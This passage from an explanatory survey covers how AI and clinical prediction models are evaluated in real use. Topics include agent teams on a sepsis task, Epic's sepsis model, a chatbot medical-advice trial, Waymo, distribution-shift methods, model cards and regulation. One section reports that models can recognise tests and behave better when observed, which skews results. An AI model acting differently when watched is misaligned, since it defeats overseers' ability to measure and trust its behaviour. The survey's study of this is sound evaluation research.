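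Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a language model check the records of each run for whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and attempted a repair. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught more of the sepsis cases than a team's, by 24 percentage points. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points.

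That is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, with two reservations. The researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not assign the three behaviours, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the result. The model that read the records also had the outcome of each run, which could have affected its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. For the news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

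The researchers also tried different ways of organising the team. This table shows the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with a single agent for comparison:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
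| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining a lead with a specification was the most dependable arrangement, but it did not fully close the gap in the second task. Nobody has yet repeated these tests with other companies' models. The tasks also forced a conflict between two goals, which many real jobs do not.

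### Models that recognise a test

Every result in this section depends on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is doubtful for current language models because they can often recognize a test from clues such as a made-up company, an unusually tidy problem or an exam-style instruction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it covers had some internal representation of the difference between an evaluation and ordinary use.

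A model that can detect a test does not necessarily change its behavior in response. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when a model does respond, it may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The first makes test results too optimistic and the second too pessimistic.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The tester will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, less than a third of the true rate. Adding more test tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

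Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, which gives testers a partial warning that the results may be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test, since it can represent the difference between tests and ordinary use internally without writing about it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they also need to compare the results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use.

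## Performance with real users and after deployment

A tester prepares the inputs of a stress test and knows what should happen for each one. Once a model is in use, its inputs come from people with their own habits and purposes, and those people act on its outputs. Records of real use can therefore reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They are also harder to interpret than test results, because several things change at once and some outcomes are never discovered.

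### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. External validation means testing a finished model on data from an institution that played no part in building it.

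The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. These are the results when a score of 6 or more triggered an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
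| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients it caught. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 alerts.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss even more cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds.

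Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies.

### When a prediction comes too late

A warning about sepsis is of little use once the doctor has started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They took each patient's highest score, but changed the point at which they stopped counting scores:

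| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment, and in 85% of sepsis cases one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. When a doctor suspects sepsis and places such an order, it enters the record and can raise the model's score. The score then partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, a problem called label leakage. Like other shortcuts, these orders predict sepsis well in past records but are missing when a warning would help most.

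An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which could account for some of the fall. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients. In one such study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this comparison relied on billing codes. Staff who were looking harder for sepsis may also have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived.

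### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For each system, they set the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they included:

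| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At every site, the new version did better than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depended much less on doctors' orders. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. These results agree fairly well with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86.

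A hospital still could not copy another's settings, since a threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour if no count is available. This left 70% of the cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of all cases.

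The new version of the Epic sepsis model did worst at the two sites that consisted only of large referral hospitals, which had more sepsis and more complicated patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a similar pattern for the first version. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had moved to the new one.

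### Different definitions of sepsis and of success

The outcome's definition can change a score as much as a change of hospital. Dutta and colleagues recorded the revised model's scores for 198,494 visits in one health system without showing them to clinicians. They then compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
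| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before treatment. In one of their checks, though, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count results by patient or by prediction. Suppose a patient gets 400 scores before developing sepsis, and 20 are above the alert threshold, including two in the last eight hours. This is one success if counted by patient, but two correct alerts and 18 false ones if counted by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 by patient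 and 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. The 0.62 may not apply elsewhere, because they used a version of the model without local retraining and other researchers have found smaller differences between the two ways of counting. Still, the comparison shows that a single AUC may not reflect how the alerts would seem to a nurse.

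Even the formal onset time may be the wrong target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Dutta and colleagues measured a median warning time of 3.4 hours before that onset, so the warning could often come after a clinician would want to act.

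### People using chatbots for medical advice

Members of the public who consult a chatbot have to decide what to mention, whereas doctors enter sepsis data in a standard record. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied the effect of this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and gave the full scenarios directly to the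 models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario, a loss of roughly 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left the condition out of their answers.

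Participants often gave too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message described only part of the problem. Seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble recognising the good suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and the participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

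Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. When another language model played the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

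Testing a model alone does not show which facts people will mention, whether the model will ask for the rest, or whether people will recognise the right suggestion and follow it. The ChatGPT Health vignettes had this gap too, because each message already contained the facts the researchers thought necessary. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that the fault often lies in unstated assumptions rather than poor benchmark design, and that benchmarks cannot check some of those assumptions. Medical training may not remove the problem, since Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and worse than the system did alone.

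The trial used models that are now old, and its participants only imagined being ill. Current models may draw out more information, but testing that would take another trial with people, because higher exam scores would not show it.

### Waymo's average and its freeway failures

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles on public roads for some risks to be measured directly. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune also reported that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries,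 but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

Waymo's cars can have a good average safety record and still fail repeatedly at road closures, because closures make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, an 82% reduction. If a fault at closures caused ten more, the reduction would still be 81%. The actual failures would not have changed the figure at all, because it counts only crashes with injuries, not cars that enter a closed road and hit nobody.

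Total mileage is also weak evidence about any one situation. If the cars had encountered 30 closures and handled every one correctly, their failure rate could still be as high as about 10% per closure, by the rule of three. Cars that share software may repeat the same mistake wherever they encounter the same layout, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more varied. A simulation could include thousands of closures, but only if someone thought to add them.

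Waymo did the analysis itself. The result depends on which human drivers it is compared with and on how many human crashes go unreported. The choice of drivers matters because crash rates differ between cities and types of road. Outsiders with the full data could check these choices. The distance driven is large enough to give a useful estimate for injuries, but by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the estimate for deaths is much less useful.

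### Which group declined, and why

When a model's performance falls, the average cannot show who was affected or why. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that first looks for the affected subgroup and then for the variables responsible. It needs labelled data from both the old and new settings.

Write *Z*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) for the model's average loss on people with features *x* in the old setting, and *Z*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) for the same quantity in the new one. The change in average loss then has two parts:

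E<sub>1</sub>[*Z*<sub>1</sub>] − E<sub>0</sub>[*Z*<sub>0</sub>] = (E<sub>1</sub>[*Z*<sub>0</sub>] − E<sub>0</sub>[*Z*<sub>0</sub>]) + E<sub>1</sub>[*Z*<sub>1</sub> − *Z*<sub>0</sub>]

A change in a model's error rate after deployment can come from covariate shift, a different mix of people, and from concept shift, a different relation between features and outcomes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for young patients and 15% for old ones, and a fifth of patients are old. Its average error rate is 7%. At a new hospital, two fifths of patients are old and their error rate is 25%, so the average is 13%. The change in ages alone would raise the average to 9% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%), so it accounts for two of the six extra percentage points. Concept shift among old patients accounts for the other four.

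SHIFT tests whether either kind of shift has harmed any subgroup of at least a minimum size by more than a chosen amount, with both thresholds set by the user. The program searches part of the data for the subgroup that appears most likely to have been harmed, then tests that subgroup on the rest. If the test is significant, the program checks, for one set of variables at a time, whether a shift in that set alone could explain the harm. Each set remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. With little data, variables that did not contribute to the harm may therefore remain, so a person still has to investigate.

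Singh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients, covariate shift lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. The program flagged the number of emergency visits as the most likely cause. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

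In another test of SHIFT, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, and a targeted update based on SHIFT raised it to 0.748. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted one is uncertain. SHIFT can also miss real problems: in simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a harmful covariate shift 94% of the time but a harmful concept shift only 56% of the time.

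### When labels arrive late

SHIFT requires known outcomes, and a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's approval rate, to changes in the sizes of subgroups. It works without known outcomes, but it does not show whether the predictions have become less accurate.

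*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy itself. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When recorded listening falls, the model receives much the same numbers whether customers are listening less or the software that combines the company's tables has failed and filled in zeros. Customers are more likely to leave in the first case, but as likely to stay as before in the second.

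Existing methods assume either that the customers have changed or that the data was recorded incorrectly. Reweighting old labelled records to match the new data makes the first assumption. In a test by Leest and colleagues, this method's estimate of the model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was off by 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed but by 0.16 when the tables had failed to join. A method that assumed faulty recording was off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

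Their own method handles both causes together:

1. Check the system's logs for faults. For example, age might be missing from 60% of current records.
2. Damage old labelled records in the same way.
3. Reweight those records to match current customers, using only columns that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the old labels.

Repeating the test without one fault gives an estimate of the benefit of repairing it. For the streaming data with missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming nothing had changed.

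They also followed the model through twelve weeks of data in which labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed join affected many records, but repairing it would have helped very little, and a faulty list of payment types mattered more. In week 8, the rate at which customers left had nearly doubled, and the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The cause is unknown, but if it was a concept shift, Garg and colleagues' proof implies that no method relying on old labels could have detected it.

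The faults were simulated, and in the main tests Leest and colleagues assumed that engineers had already identified them. A company with poor logs could not assume this. The method got steadily less accurate as more faults went unnoticed.

### Limits of field data

Some outcomes never enter the records. The Sepsis-3 definition requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as healthy. If the model missed that patient too, its prediction is counted as correct. Late outcomes cause a similar problem. In the loan data that Leest and colleagues used, a recent loan appears only if it was repaid or defaulted early, so the recent borrowers in the data are not typical of all recent borrowers.

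People also choose which results to publish. Wong and colleagues learned Epic's accuracy figures for the revised sepsis model in a video meeting with the company. A hospital that switches off its alerts after getting poor results may never report those results. Research hospitals are more likely than others to have staff who can evaluate a model. Published results could therefore be better or worse than those at a typical hospital.

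A deployed model is hardest to evaluate when people act on its predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model can seem to get worse because it helps prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 50 of those who would deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents 30 of them from doing so. Only 20 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20% instead of 50%. In total, 70 patients deteriorate, and the model appears to have caught 29% of cases instead of 50%. A manager who looked only at these figures might abandon a model that had helped prevent 30 patients from deteriorating.

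Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility in their 2026 study and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced. This suggests that the effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model.

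A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. That becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much treatment prompted by the model has reduced the rate of bad outcomes, and add this back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + reduction in the outcome rate/share of patients flagged

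In the example, the outcome rate fell from 10% to 7% and the model flagged 10% of patients, which gives 20% + 3%/10% = 50%. The correction worked well in simulations, but the reduction is hard to estimate with real patients because doctors treat the patients who worry them most, often for reasons missing from the records. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it cannot yet correct the results of a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

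## How results are reported

Hospitals that buy a model see a summary of its test results, usually from the developer, and rarely see the data behind the scores. Even a truthful summary can hide failures that the tests found.

### What a report has to contain

Suppose a developer sells a model that examines photographs of skin lesions and flags those a dermatologist should see. The developer tests it on 1,000 malignant lesions. All the figures in this table are invented:

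| Slice | Malignant lesions | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, clinic camera | 600 | 576 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Lighter skin, phone | 250 | 230 | 92% | 88–95% |
| Darker skin, clinic camera | 120 | 108 | 90% | 83–94% |
| Darker skin, phone | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 93% | 91–95% |

Reported as a single average, the same results would show that the model found 93% of malignant lesions. That figure is correct and has a narrow interval, but 600 of the 1,000 cases come from lighter-skinned patients photographed in a clinic, and the model missed four in ten malignant lesions in darker-skinned patients who used a phone.

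That last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 lesions. Buyers can also use the breakdown to recalculate the average for their own patients. If everyone used a phone and a quarter of the lesions were on darker skin, the model would find about 84% of malignant lesions (0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 60%).

A complete report would also give:

- the intended use, such as helping family doctors decide whom to refer, so that readers can judge whether these are the right slices
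- the metric and the threshold, with the same breakdown for benign lesions, because a model that flagged every photograph would find all the malignant ones
- the scenarios left out, such as children or lesions under a nail
- the worst result, next to the average and not only in an appendix
- the number of slices examined, including any missing from the table
- the version of the model, because a retrained copy may behave differently

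The number of slices matters because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true detection rate is 90% in each of 20 slices, and each slice has 30 lesions, the lowest score will typically be about 80%. But a score of 60% would be hard to explain by chance, even as the lowest of 200 scores.

### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting their results. They proposed the model card, a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

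The factors section of a model card is the most useful section for identifying untested scenarios. The developer first lists everything likely to affect performance, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as poor light. The developer then lists the factors the test measured and explains any difference between the two lists. Mitchell and colleagues' example card, for a model that detects smiles, includes skin type, camera, lens and lighting among the relevant factors. They measured only sex and age group, because the public photographs they used had no labels for the others. Readers can therefore see that the model has not been checked by skin type.

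The results section of a model card breaks performance down by each factor and by combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. In one example, when a smile detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. In another, version 1 of a program that scores comments for toxicity did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 treated groups more equally, so a card for one version would be inaccurate for the other.

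Model cards work less well for general-purpose language models. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates such models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A language model's answers can also change with the settings that control how it picks words, or from one run to the next. *Position* (2026) proposes "fairness cards", on which developers would have to report results for each slice, the settings used, and how much results vary between runs. Developers would also have to date each evaluation and number each version of the prompts, so that readers could compare successive models.

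### What developers disclose

Many developers publish model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Two surveys of these cards reached very different results. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked the cards of 500 models by hand and found that about 74% had no information about evaluation, 96% lacked the required details on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% did not list unsuitable uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that, in a sample of 100 cards, over 90% included evaluation metrics and roughly 60% listed unsuitable uses. Developers in that sample often mentioned limitations and bias but rarely described them in depth.

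The two surveys used different samples and different rules for counting. The first covered only models that classify the sentiment of a text, while the second covered many kinds of model and seems to have counted brief mentions. The 90% figure doesn't show how many cards report contextual performance, because a card that gives only one average score still contains an evaluation metric.

A detailed model card is also weak evidence that the model is good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* tested its models and found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed.

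Public summaries of AI-enabled medical devices often lack data by sex or age, even though a regulator reviews the devices before sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices. Of those studies, 29% included data by sex and 23% addressed age groups, so the summaries gave data by sex for only about one device in six.

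A company may have tested a subgroup even if the public summary gives no results for it, since the company's confidential submission to the FDA may contain more. But a hospital that sees only the summary cannot use those results. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (2026) warns that even summaries with subgroup results may not explain who is responsible for dealing with harm or how patients can challenge a decision.

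Published studies fill some of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, so most of the researchers had recorded at least one characteristic they could have used to break down their results. Only 83 studies (15%) gave performance for any such group, and six of those left out the group sizes. Some results may have been omitted because the groups were small, but readers would still have learned more from a result with a wide confidence interval than from no result.

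Japanese buyers get even less from package inserts, the information sheets supplied with a product. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three (15%) gave results by make of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. The review calls the differences substantial, but a gap of four percentage points in detection could easily be chance in a small test, so a reader would need to know how many nodules were tested. The difference in false positives would matter more to a radiologist who has to check each one.

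### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the broadest reporting rules, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A July 2026 amendment set these later dates. It did not change the reporting provisions described here, according to an unofficial list of the changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

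According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on sale when the rules take effect will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A hospital could therefore be using an older model in 2029 without the information the law requires for a new one.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to give instructions to the organisation using its system. These must include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a phrase the article does not define. Article 15 requires the provider to declare both the accuracy levels and the metrics used, but sets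 no minimum accuracy. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. The documentation is mainly for regulators, and it must include:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- the main characteristics of the test data
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
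- the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used
- an explanation of why the metrics suit the system

This list includes group results without the qualifier "when appropriate", although the whole list applies only "as applicable". Regulators may therefore see a breakdown that buyers do not. None of the three provisions mentions confidence intervals, decision thresholds or the number of slices examined. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording by reporting 60% for the worst slice in the invented table without disclosing that the figure came from 30 lesions. Technical standards could require these details, but the Act itself doesn't.

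### What the FDA and medical journals ask for

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which has no legal force, asks companies to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It recommends separate results by patient characteristics, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. If a device can run at several thresholds, the company should report performance at each one, including for subgroups where applicable. The company should also describe all known limitations, such as having few training examples of a rare form of a disease. The guidance includes a sample model card, but companies do not have to use one.

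That document is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. It has already published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, but the paper sets no current requirements, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026).

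Two professional checklists cover research papers rather than products. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 main items for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Researchers who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and say whether they registered the study. STARD-AI, published in 2025, has 40 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It expands an older checklist with items on datasets, algorithmic bias and fairness. Both are voluntary, though a journal can require authors to follow them. They can improve published research, but they don't affect companies that publish no studies.

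### Contextual robustness scores from NIST

NIST has tried to build a measure of performance in context through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The programme defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to keep performing well in a variety of real settings, given what users expect there. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications in a pilot.

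NIST tested applications in three scenarios, in which an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a user's diet, or give accurate travel advice. It used three methods: a fixed list of prompts, people trying to make the applications break their rules (red teaming), and people using them for ordinary purposes (field testing). Annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

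NIST combines all this into a Contextual Robustness Index from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) gives these examples:

| | Travel advice, Application A | Television, Application B | Meals, Application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each column is the worst of the three results. This is sensible for a risk score because an average would have hidden the meal planner's poor result on the fixed prompts. NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task.

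The meal planner also shows why readers need the separate results as well as the overall score. That score comes entirely from eight fixed prompts, which included requests involving a nut allergy and coeliac disease. Field testers found much less risk, perhaps because few of them had such needs. Someone with a nut allergy should probably give more weight to the fixed-prompt results, while someone with no dietary restrictions could reasonably rely more on the field tests.

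How NIST combines the answers can change the overall score. For the television application, the five questionnaire items in field testing scored 0.0, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00. The 0.0 came from a question about whether the application had revealed spoilers, the main risk in that scenario. The combined questionnaire score is 5.00, which matches the median of the five items, so the good result on spoilers had no effect on it. If NIST had used the average, 3.33, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the worst result, and the overall score would have been 3.55.

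*Branching Out* (2025) describes the underlying method, called a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the scores on the branches below it. The tree's main advantage over a plain index is that anyone with the full tree can make this sort of check.

The pilot also showed that human judgements of failure can be uncertain. In the first set, annotators judged that an application had broken a rule in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they could not tell in 111. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases (18%). Both sets include conversations with people who were trying to cause violations, so neither gives a rate for ordinary use.

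The example scores have no margins of error, and NIST lists measuring uncertainty as future work. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind. ARIA is a research programme, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that it is not designed for oversight or certification, so the scores do not show whether an application is safe enough to sell.

### Favourable slices

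A developer can make a model look better without publishing a single false number. Grouping the invented skin lesions differently changes the worst result:

| How the developer divides the cases | Worst slice | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By camera only | Phone | 89% |
| By skin only | Darker skin | 84% |
| By skin and camera | Darker skin, phone | 60% |

A company can also make a model look more accurate by choosing which test site to report. If the model's true accuracy is 85% at each of ten hospitals, and each test has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best of the ten scores will typically be about 90%. If the company publishes only that score, it is reporting a real test, but readers have no way of knowing about the other nine.

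Companies have a reason not to report results by group. A developer who reports a score of 60% for one group may lose a sale to a competitor who never measured that group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers also have an incentive to report these results, because buyers with detailed model cards can choose the model that suits their purpose. If the cards became standard, buyers could compare models directly. But this works only if buyers ask every developer for the same breakdown and treat a missing result as a bad sign. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and that standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

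*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that combines published evaluations of language models and measures how completely developers have reported them. The paper warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of good testing. The system does not judge whether a result is good enough for a particular use. It records contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data, only as free text that does not affect the score. A developer could therefore get a full score for documenting a contaminated test.

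### Privacy and trade secrets

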